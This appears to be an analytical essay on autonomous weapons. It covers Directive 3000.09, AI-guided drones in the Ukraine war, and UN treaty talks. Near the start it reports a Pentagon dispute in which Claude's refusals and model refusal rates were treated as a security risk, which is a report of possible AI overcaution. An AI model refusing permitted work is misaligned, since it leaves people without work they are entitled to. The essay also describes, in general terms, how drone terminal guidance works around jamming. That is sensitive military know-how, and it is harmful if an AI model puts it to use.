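In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first one, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe explained in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that, according to the majority, the second law did not require a bad motive, only that the Pentagon reasonably believed Claude posed a risk. The Pentagon's evidence was that Claude had refused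 to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the law also required malicious intent.

The two judges in the majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, and accepted that a machine's refusal could be a security risk. This is awkward for Arkin, because his governor is meant to refuse some attacks. Arkin could answer that his governor enforces the armed forces' own rules, whereas Claude follows rules written by its supplier.

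In the tests by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many wartime scenarios as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The military may use specially adapted versions of these models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it makes it less likely that refusals alone explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

OpenAI kept its Pentagon work while describing limits that sound much like Anthropic's. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that OpenAI's July 2026 principles bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The limits in the contract language OpenAI published in February were narrower. That language allowed all lawful purposes and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law,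 regulation or Pentagon policy required human control.

That condition matters because Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but not human control of each attack. If the Pentagon loosened the directive, OpenAI's limit might loosen too. Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even if the policy changed. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work without such exceptions.

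Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, and a think tank aligned with Trump opposed it.

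On 18 November, the government urged the court to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court did not appear to have decided by early December, so the second designation still stood. Michael had said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or for its supply chain.

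### Restraint or licence?

Critics of Directive 3000.09 regard it as permission to build autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised version an inadequate response to the dangers, and Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed it with the group, argued that it could make the weapons easier to develop. They have a point, because the directive does not prohibit building a robot that hunts people and sets out the steps for getting one approved.

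Those steps are also the best argument that the directive restrains the Pentagon. Three senior officials have to approve the weapon twice, and they would struggle to blame a contractor if the weapon later attacked a school bus. The manager of a weapons programme might well keep an operator in the loop just to avoid the review. The directive also requires tests and limits on time and area that a general promise to obey the law would not guarantee.

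As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the review the Pentagon had introduced seven years earlier, according to a Congressional Research Service finding quoted by Human Rights Watch. Managers may have avoided the review, but the Pentagon may also have reviewed weapons secretly or not enforced the policy. In January 2023 an official refused to tell campaigners whether any weapon had been reviewed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped one.

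The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help developers through the review, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Clearer instructions may improve weapons by leading developers to test them properly. They also make approval less daunting, which can make the weapons more likely to be built.

The evidence is better on whether the Pentagon follows its principles for AI in general. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarised the findings. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project after deployment.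 The office that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten positions.

The projects included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage. The principles were nonbinding guidance. But the directive relies on the same principles and requires monitoring for any autonomous weapon that goes through the senior review, so the staff shortage probably weakens the directive too.

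The directive regulates how the Pentagon decides whether to build an autonomous weapon much more than it limits the decision itself. It is a real restraint when the officials in charge are cautious, but a weak one when they mainly want speed. They can also rewrite the directive or waive the review. A law would be harder to change. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but that approval does not bind the Pentagon.

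## Drones that finish the attack themselves in Ukraine

American planners worried that an enemy would jam the radio links to their drones. In Ukraine both armies do this constantly, so engineers on both sides have built drones that can finish an attack their pilot has begun. The usual weapon is a small first-person-view (FPV) drone that carries explosives. A pilot steers it into the target by watching video from its camera.

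Steering an FPV drone is hard even without jamming. The video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and in that time a truck at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres. Hills and buildings also block the signal. The Washington think tank CSIS interviewed pilots for its March 2025 report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. They put the success rate of most cheap FPV missions at 10 to 15 per cent, though very skilled pilots managed 30 to 50 per cent.

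### When the link fails

A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal with a stronger one on the same frequencies. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, so a drone often loses its pilot during the final approach. Terminal guidance, which Ukrainians call last-mile navigation, covers that gap. With the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, an attack goes like this:

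1. The pilot flies towards the target area while the screen shows how much interference there is.
2. If the drone meets jamming on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control, which holds its height, speed and direction until it comes out the other side.
3. The pilot finds a target in the video and locks the drone onto it, preferably from beyond the jammer's range.
4. The software keeps the target in view and steers the drone into it. The pilot can adjust the aim slightly if the link still works, and the drone carries on alone if it does not.

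Russia's Molniya, a winged drone made of foam and plywood, follows a moving object that stands out from its background and does not classify it as a tank or anything else, according to Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The Kyiv Independent compared the technique to the focus tracking in a good ordinary camera. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a drone like this would count as semi-autonomous, because an operator selects the target.

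Terminal guidance is only one of several functions that people call autonomy in this war.

| Function | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Follows a target that the pilot picked | VGI-9, Molniya |
| Navigation without satellites | Finds its position by comparing what its sensors detect with stored images and maps | Ukraine's long-range drones |
| Automatic target recognition | Finds objects and labels them by type | ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on for drones |
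| Target selection | Attacks something that no person picked | Reported for Russia's V2U |

A weapon can have one of these functions without the others. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone flies more than a thousand kilometres to Russian oil refineries and navigates part of the way by itself, but a person mostly controls its final approach. With an FPV drone that has terminal guidance, a person flies the drone towards the target and the drone steers itself through the final approach.

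Recognition and selection are harder to distinguish. ZIR can identify infantry, tanks, trucks and civilian cars, and it detects targets from about a kilometre away. It is an aid if it shows targets to a pilot who then chooses, but an autonomous weapon if it attacks the first tank it finds. The difference may be a few lines of code. ZIR's makers told CSIS that they wanted to reach full autonomy.

### How often they hit

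The most widely quoted figures come from interviews. According to CSIS, such guidance raised the share of attacks that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The numbers reflect a consensus among people from several military organisations and companies rather than measurements, and some of those companies sell the equipment. CSIS also reported that units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This follows from the hit rates, so it is not separate evidence. A unit needs about eight drones on average if 12 per cent hit, and fewer than two if 75 per cent do.

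One brigade fitted its drones with a module costing about $70 from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. Preliminary data showed the drones' attack success rate rising from 20 to 80 per cent, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). These figures would exaggerate the improvement if the brigade gave the modules to its best pilots or tried them on easier targets.

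The clearest test was a September 2026 range trial of guidance modules from seven companies, described in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone flew two kilometres, locked onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, beyond the reach of a portable jammer, and attacked without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven companies passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts.

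If every module had the same chance *p* of hitting, its chance of passing would be

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If the modules hit about 76 per cent of the time, six of the seven companies would pass on average, and that rate is close to what CSIS's interviewees said. But seven companies is a very small sample, and modules that hit only 60 per cent of the time would do this well in nearly one trial out of four. The ministry did not mention any jamming or decoys in the trial, and no pilots flew the same course by hand for comparison. Hitting a vehicle is also easier than destroying it. Soldiers told CSIS that guided drones usually hit a tank, but not necessarily at its weakest point.

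How many of these drones are in use is less clear. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it produced that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote both the CSIS study and the later one on Russia, estimated that the military aimed to have guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, or roughly a million, according to Breaking Defense (2025). In September 2026 the defence ministry announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January, but without the starting number this doesn't show how many there were. By then more than 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI drones, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026).

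Low prices have helped the technology spread in Russia too. A basic Molniya cost around $300 at first, and one with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000. A Lancet, an older Russian attack drone, costs about $50,000. Bondar cites Russian reports of roughly 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, against 400 of the Lancet. All the mass-produced Molniyas have basic AI functions, but the launch figures do not show how often a drone had to finish an attack alone.

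### Weapons that choose for themselves

In March 2025, Bondar found no fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield. A year later, she concluded that Russia had "likely" used one, a small attack drone called the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who took apart captured V2Us found an Nvidia minicomputer that reportedly ran YOLOv5, a common image-recognition program. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems for the mobile phone network, but those from October and November had no means of contacting an operator.

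The missing modem shows that nobody could have picked a target after launch. The drone could have selected one itself or flown to fixed coordinates, which it can do without recognizing a target. Its computer and recognition software make selection by the drone more likely.

Reports of V2Us in combat are weaker evidence. In May 2025, seven reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. But the V2Us recovered over the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the group. Ukrainian specialists also doubted a similar claim by the Lancet's Russian manufacturer about a strike on a Ukrainian naval drone, because the flight path in the video looked to them like a human pilot's.

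Investigators have published more about an attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Russian Molniya heading for a petrol station hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported in The New York Times that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where it chose its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a Russian news site's summary of the investigation, lists the evidence:

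- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator.
- The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them sent radio signals.
- The Nvidia computer was unencrypted, and it held images of the terrain along the route.
- Ukrainian experts said the code showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack.

Nearly all of this information comes from one side in the war, though Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that its computers were inside two other drones recovered in the city. Bondar told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system.

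The headline makes the drone's role in the decision seem clearer than it is. Directive 3000.09 might class a drone that chooses among the tanks and pumps of one petrol station as semi-autonomous, because an operator picked that group of targets. The people who sent the drone had already decided to attack a place where civilians buy fuel.

The best evidence on the Ukrainian side comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until the summer of 2026, who said that Ukrainian forces were testing AI that selects targets by itself in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. No deaths had been reported from those tests by August. Analysts have also described Ukraine's Hornet drones in terms that fit an autonomous weapon. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes said that Ukraine could launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto military targets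 as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). He did not say whether a person approves each attack.

The most dramatic claim, and the least supported, comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He said that around the middle of 2024, ten drones in a "Terminator mode" cut their own radio links, searched for Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar and killed some of them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this. If the account is true, the attack happened months before Bondar's interviewees told her that no such weapons were in use.

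### What Ukrainians want from autonomy

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, which explains most of what its officials say about robots. Officers and manufacturers repeatedly told CSIS that their goal was to take people out of direct combat. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, found that Kyiv also hoped drones would make up for Russia's advantage in artillery. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* quotes the minister's reason: "That is how we save the lives of our soldiers."

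Keeping soldiers out of danger does not by itself require machines to choose targets. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, all operated remotely by people. The attack kept soldiers out of danger but still required many operators. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, wants to remove that requirement. He told The Kyiv Independent that full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100".

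After terminal guidance, Azhnyuk plans to add automatic bombing, automatic targeting, navigation without satellites, and automatic take-off and landing, one at a time. Eventually, pilots would only launch the drone and mark a point on a map. The drone would fly there, attack and return in radio silence.

Fedorov also wanted autonomous weapons as a deterrent. He called them "the new nuclear weapons" and said they would protect the countries that had them, according to razomua.media. An aide said he envisioned a front line where robots fight each other and there are no people. His strategy had caused conflict within the military command.

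The defence ministry's official position, repeated in September 2026, is that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". For some weapons, it is clear what the human decides. Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region* describes a new interceptor that automates 95 per cent of the work of shooting down Russia's Shahed attack drones, but leaves the operator to select the Shahed and order the attack. Canning's rule would let a machine attack such a target on its own.

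The ministry's sentence is ambiguous when applied to a Hornet. An officer who launches one towards a road has decided to strike but has not chosen which truck to hit. In early 2025, Ukrainian law and policy had no definition of an autonomous weapon that would settle the matter.

Ukrainian specialists who want to keep the operator often give practical reasons. One told UNN, in *Without GPS and constant communication*, that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone might develop a fault on the way and threaten Ukrainian troops or civilians. He expected operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term. But he also described an operator guiding a drone to the right area and then letting it search for the target by itself, which would leave the choice of target to the machine. Better software would also weaken his objection about faults.

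### Three older predictions

Arkin predicted that robots would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. The hit rates do not test this, because they measure how often drones reached the targets their pilots picked, not whether the pilots were right to pick them. Better guidance could reduce civilian harm because fewer drones would go astray, but it could also increase it, because a pilot who has lost the link cannot call off the attack if civilians approach the target. A fair test would compare civilian deaths per attack for drones with and without guidance, in similar places.

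Arkin's governor would have checked for protected places before allowing an attack, so the deaths in Zaporizhzhia do not refute him either. They show that a machine's accuracy does little to protect civilians from people who aim at civilian places. Local air-defence officials said Russia was deliberately testing its autonomous drones on such targets, including petrol pumps and propane tanks.

The war much better supports the prediction that military need would spread autonomy. Jamming made remote control unreliable, as Arkin had expected, and both armies now put guidance on cheap drones. But they mostly needed drones that could finish the last few hundred metres on their own, which does not require the drones to choose a target. Both sides can also avoid jamming by steering drones through fibre-optic cable, although the cable is heavy and shortens the flight. In September 2025 Russian forces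 were fitting cables even to Molniyas, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Military need is a stronger reason to let drones choose targets deep behind the front, where a pilot may have no link at all.

Each side's progress could also be a sign of the arms race that Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud feared. The evidence doesn't show whether the two armies are reacting to each other or independently solving the same problem.

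The third prediction was that human control would weaken gradually. Armin Krishnan, for example, worried that this would happen as each operator took on more machines. A source in the Russian arms industry claimed in 2025 that AI already let one operator control several FPV drones, but nobody has shown how closely such an operator watches each attack. Azhnyuk's plan is also gradual. Most of the guided drones whose workings are public still need a pilot to pick the target.

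Jamming makes it hard to move gradually from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, because a supervisor needs a working link as much as a pilot does. The V2U seems to have skipped the supervised stage. Its builders removed the modem between July and October 2025, and after that nobody could stop the drone in flight.

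## Attempts to agree on common rules

Arkin designed robots that could lawfully kill, but he never ruled out banning them. He had told Ubois that he would not oppose a treaty. In 2013 he went further in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, supporting a call for a moratorium on such weapons until they met international standards. The call came from Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the UN.

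Arkin (2015) also argued that the halt should last until governments had agreed on what they were regulating and researchers had found out whether robots could reduce civilian deaths. He would accept a ban if they could not, but otherwise wanted armies to introduce the robots gradually and alongside soldiers. He compared them to precision-guided bombs, which Human Rights Watch had urged armies to use in cities. If a robot spared more civilians than a soldier, armies might have a similar duty to use it, which a ban would prevent them from fulfilling.

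The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted more permanent rules. In April 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) asked governments to finish a treaty by the end of 2019 that would pre-emptively ban fully autonomous weapons.

In the short run, a moratorium and a ban would have much the same effect, but good test results would end Arkin's moratorium and not a ban. Such tests could at least address Sharkey's worry about civilians. Asaro had no reason to accept them, since he thought a machine should not kill people however well it recognised them.

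Arkin's plan also had two practical gaps. He wanted to halt development of the weapons while continuing the research that would show whether they worked, but a prototype can be part of either. He also did not name anyone to judge the results, and an army that had paid for a robot would be a poor choice because it would have a stake in the outcome.

### A compromise between opponents

In 2019 Arkin joined Stuart Russell, Paul Scharre, Toby Walsh and three other researchers to look for measures that people on different sides could support. Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, had predicted two years earlier that these would be "weapons of mass destruction" and that countries would ban them, according to Common Dreams (2017). The group's roadmap, *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019), acknowledged both the moral dangers of the weapons and the chance that AI could reduce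 harm to civilians. It made five proposals:

1. A five-year, renewable moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons that attack people.
2. Principles for human involvement in the use of force.
3. Measures to stop autonomous systems from escalating a conflict by accident.
4. Measures to keep the weapons from criminals, terrorists and rogue states.
5. Research on reducing civilian harm and helping weapons comply with the law.

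The moratorium would not cover weapons that attack vehicles or equipment, a distinction much like Canning's. It might also exempt some defensive weapons, such as supervised guns that protect a base.

Russell and Walsh gave up the most. They had wanted a ban but settled for a pause that could expire. They also left armies free to build autonomous weapons for use against tanks and ships. Scharre had helped write Directive 3000.09, which has no rule against targeting people, and he accepted a stricter limit. Arkin accepted a halt to the kind of robot his governor was meant for, but he already supported a moratorium, and the research he wanted could continue.

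The group did not settle whether a machine that passed every test should be allowed to kill people. A moratorium only postpones that question. Governments did not adopt the proposed moratorium. If they had adopted it in 2019, they would have had to decide by 2024 whether to renew it.

### What the Red Cross would ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, published a proposal in May 2021 that has since shaped the demands of many governments. It would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and those that target people. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only in places without civilians. The rules would limit how long a weapon operated, how far it ranged and how many attacks it made. A person would have to supervise it and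 be able to switch it off.

The ban on unpredictable weapons follows fairly directly from existing law, which requires a commander to judge before an attack whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. A commander cannot do this without a good idea of what the weapon will hit. The Red Cross contrasts unpredictable weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

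The ban on targeting people is more controversial, because the law lets soldiers shoot enemy soldiers. Supporters of the ban argue that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. A practical reason for the ban is that a person may surrender, collapse or turn out to be a civilian, and a machine may not notice. But the crew of a tank can surrender too, and Sparrow's example of a sinking warship shows that a weapon aimed at objects can also fail to recognize when its target is out of the fight.

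The roadmap and the Red Cross proposal would treat the same weapons differently.

| Weapon | 2019 roadmap | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that selects and attacks people | Paused for five years, with possible exceptions | Banned |
| Robot that hunts tanks in an empty desert | Outside the moratorium | Allowed with limits on time, area and number of attacks |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles | Outside the moratorium | Allowed with limits |
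| Anti-tank weapon that keeps learning and becomes unpredictable | Outside the moratorium | Banned |

Predictability is a matter of degree, however. Wendell Wallach, Allen's co-author and a supporter of a ban, argued in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that any complex system occasionally does something its operators did not expect. The Patriot missile system, for example, was familiar and tested when it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Each software update can change how a system behaves, so engineers have to test it again, and nobody can keep retesting a weapon that is always learning. The drafters of a treaty would therefore have to specify how much uncertainty is too much.

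Campaigners have adopted a similar structure. In *Addressing the Threat of Autonomous Weapons*, Bolton, Byrne and colleagues (2021) wanted to prohibit some weapons and require human control over the use of force. More than 120 countries support negotiating a treaty with these two parts, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). This aim is more modest than the complete ban ICRAC demanded in 2014, and it could still allow ships' missile defences.

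### Control or judgment?

Campaigners for a ban introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", the demand that a person have enough understanding of each use of force, and enough power over it, to be held responsible for it. By 2016 nearly every country in the UN talks had adopted the phrase but did not agree on what it required. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* quoted Heather Roff, a researcher trying to work that out: "we all like the way it sounds, but what does it mean?"

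Wallach gave the example of an army that loads a four-legged robot with explosives and sends it to the coordinates of an enemy outpost. While the robot is walking, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital. If an officer's choice of coordinates counts as control, the army has met the requirement even if the robot blows up the patients. A stricter definition would require someone to check the site again before the explosion. But that definition would also rule out many cruise missiles, which commanders can do little to redirect after launch, and countries that own such missiles are unlikely to give them up.

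The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of Directive 3000.09, which supporters of a ban think is too loose, according to MPR News' *Autonomous killer robots in battle* (2016). An officer can exercise judgment hours before a weapon fires, whereas "control" suggests that he can still change the outcome. A government that wants its weapons to work when an enemy jams the radio therefore has a practical reason to prefer "judgment".

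Even people who accept the word "control" mean different things by it. Arkin called meaningful human control "something everyone wants" and thought a robot could be under such control with a human on the loop, able to override it while it operated. Wallach wanted a human in the loop to authorise each attack as it happened, and said that supervision was not enough.

The word "autonomous" causes similar trouble. British diplomats applied it only to machines with nearly human abilities. No such weapon exists, so a ban using that definition would not have required Britain to give up any weapons. The campaign applied the word to any machine that performs a task without immediate human intervention, which includes much equipment already in service. An early example, noted in Nature, is the Mark 24 Fido, an American torpedo that used microphones to home in on German submarines in 1943.

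Scharre (2017) thought the choice between "meaningful", "appropriate" and "necessary" mattered less than working out why people should be involved at all. His think tank, the Center for a New American Security, made the related point in CNAS (2018) that rules written around current technology will go out of date, whereas a rule about the human's role need not. This is good advice for starting a negotiation, but the wording agreed by the end determines which weapons are legal.

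### Geneva and New York

Most negotiations have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as blinding lasers. At the first meeting, in 2014, Arkin and Sharkey debated the technology in front of the delegates, according to Stop Killer Robots (2014). Two years later, 94 countries met and agreed to recommend a formal group of government experts. By the end of 2016, nineteen countries had called for a ban.

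The expert group first met in November 2017. Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018) welcomed the process and called for negotiations to produce a ban by the end of 2019. Instead, the governments adopted eleven guiding principles that year. Among other things, these affirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. Germany called the principles an important milestone and a "politically binding regulation", while the campaign thought the talks were moving "at a snail's pace", according to Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink*. Russia held that existing law was enough if countries followed it.

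That November the governments scheduled ten more days of talks for 2020 and ten to twenty for 2021 (Stop Killer Robots, *Report on Activities*, 2020). In 2021, Chile and Mexico were among the countries that argued for new rules (Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, 2023). The United States called for a "non-binding code of conduct" (Russell, 2022).

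The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch accused India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using this rule to prevent negotiations on a binding treaty. The rule gives the countries that are building autonomous weapons a reason to keep taking part in the talks, but little reason to compromise, since nothing can be adopted without their agreement.

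Supporters of a treaty therefore turned to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross urged governments to agree a treaty by 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons*. That December the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions and Belarus, North Korea and Russia voting against.

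Agreement was further off than these majorities suggest. The 2024 resolution arranged only consultations, not treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch attributes this to strong opposition from a few countries, notably the United States. Officials from 96 countries attended the consultations in May 2025, and many called for a treaty.

The Geneva experts meanwhile worked on a text. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) said that the text contained useful elements for rules on human control but did not deal with weapons that target people. The experts had thus made more progress on human control than on whether a machine may target people, a question that is harder to answer vaguely.

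Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed starting negotiations on binding rules at a conference that November. The proposal failed, and on 21 November 2026 the conference agreed that the experts should "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop such weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times. Campaigners accused both countries of blocking stronger language and complained most about Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak text to opposition from big arms producers, including both countries.

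Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have two years to draft a possible agreement, but the consensus rule still lets any government that dislikes the result block it in 2028.

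Countries that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as countries did in the 1990s after the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines. That separate process led to the Ottawa treaty, which 162 countries had joined by the time Wallach wrote. Stop Killer Robots wants willing governments to do the same if the others refuse. But China, Russia and the United States stayed out of the mine treaty, as Arkin noted in his paper for UNODA, and they would probably stay out of this one too.

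### Promises instead of a treaty

The United States has promoted voluntary commitments instead. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, it announced a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By November 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it. They promised, among other things, to review the legality of AI weapons, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

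The declaration, which the American government regarded as an extension of Directive 3000.09, has similar strengths and weaknesses to the directive. It covers much more than autonomous weapons, including software that only advises commanders. It may also have spread good habits, such as proper testing, to armed forces that had no policy. But it bans no weapons, and its commitments are not legally binding.

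Voluntary commitments and treaties can support each other, since armies that already review and test their weapons would find a treaty easier to obey. But a government can also cite its voluntary promises as a reason not to sign anything stronger. Germany has described the eleven principles as "politically binding", which shows how far such language can be stretched. One test of a voluntary declaration is whether any signatory has given up a weapon it would otherwise have built, and there is no public evidence that any has.

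### Could anyone enforce a ban?

Arkin thought a ban "seems unenforceable even if enacted", and recalled that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139. Goertzel also thought a ban would be unenforceable. Wallach set out the problem of enforcement in more detail, although he wanted a ban.

Arms control has usually dealt with things inspectors can see. They can count missiles and warheads, work out a missile's range and check where an army keeps it. But the difference between a robot that is allowed to kill by itself and one that isn't could be a switch or a few lines of code. An army could remove the code before an inspection and put it back afterwards. Wallach argued that lethal autonomy is more a feature engineers can add to almost any weapon than a weapon in itself.

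It is also hard to prove that someone has used an autonomous weapon. Doctors can recognise the injuries from a blinding laser, and investigators can recognise a mine, but a drone leaves the same crater whether it or its pilot chose the target. The drone's parts don't help either, because many of them, like the Nvidia computer in Russia's V2U, are civilian products.

Even with full access to the software, inspectors would have to decide which of its steps amounted to a decision to kill. Suppose a drone finds twenty vehicles, labels six as tanks, ranks them and shows the top one to an operator, who has three seconds to approve an attack. If the operator approves, a person has authorized the attack, but the software has already narrowed the choice from twenty vehicles to one. Scharre asked in the MPR News article whether a robot vacuum cleaner makes a decision when it bounces off a couch, or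 a landmine when it explodes. A ban has to specify which of these steps software may perform, and an army could redesign its equipment to barely comply.

These difficulties could make a ban unfair as well as weak. Countries that obeyed it would give up a military advantage, while those that cheated might never be caught.

Supporters of a treaty reply that the laws of war have never depended entirely on inspections. The bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines have no inspection regime like those for missiles, and rely on the Red Cross and other organisations to expose violations. Human Rights Watch (2020) argued that the stigma of a banned weapon can influence even governments and armed groups outside the treaty. This is a good answer to the claim that a treaty without inspections must be useless, but it is less convincing for autonomous weapons than for mines, because shaming a government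 requires evidence of what it did.

History gives some support to both sides. In a study for CNAS (2022), Scharre and Megan Lamberth pointed out that countries have sometimes held back from using certain weapons even in total war. They drew on work by the lawyer Sean Watts on what makes a weapon easy or hard to regulate, including how effective, widely deployed and notorious it is. Killer robots are notorious, but armies rarely give up a weapon that works, and Ukraine and Russia have strong reasons to want drones that can act without a radio link.

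Engineers could make some violations easier to detect. The 2019 roadmap suggested a firing circuit that connects to the remote operator but not to the weapon's own computer. The computer could steer the drone and find targets, but no change to its code would let it fire. Inspectors would then check wiring instead of software. A government would have to allow the inspections, and its engineers could rewire the weapons later, but rewiring thousands of drones takes longer than sending out a software update and leaves more evidence. The roadmap also suggested keeping secure records of each operation, which investigators could examine after a suspicious attack.

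The wreckage of later V2U drones in Ukraine had no modems, so no person could have chosen their targets after launch, but this did not prove that the drones had chosen for themselves. A treaty could avoid that problem by requiring any drone that searches for targets to have a working link to a person. A missing antenna would then be strong evidence of a violation. The rule would not catch a drone whose operator had a link but never used it, and armies that expect jamming would object to it.

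To deal with the unclear line between lethal and other decisions, Wallach suggested starting with the broad principle that only moral agents should make life-and-death decisions about humans, rather than with a precise definition. Governments would then agree on the clearest cases, such as forbidding autonomous weapons to launch nuclear warheads, and discuss the doubtful ones afterwards. They would allow exceptions, such as for missile defence, and any country that wanted another would have to show that it could control the weapon. Sauer also thought a ban could reasonably exempt systems that only shoot down incoming munitions. This approach would leave open Scharre's question about what a decision is, but courts already apply vague terms such as "excessive" civilian harm, and governments adopted that rule without first agreeing on a formula.

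*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal by Simmons-Edler and colleagues to combine a ban on weapons that operate independently of people with more openness about which autonomous weapons countries have and plan to build. This openness would help reassure governments about their rivals, but they would have to give up some military advantage because armies keep such details secret.

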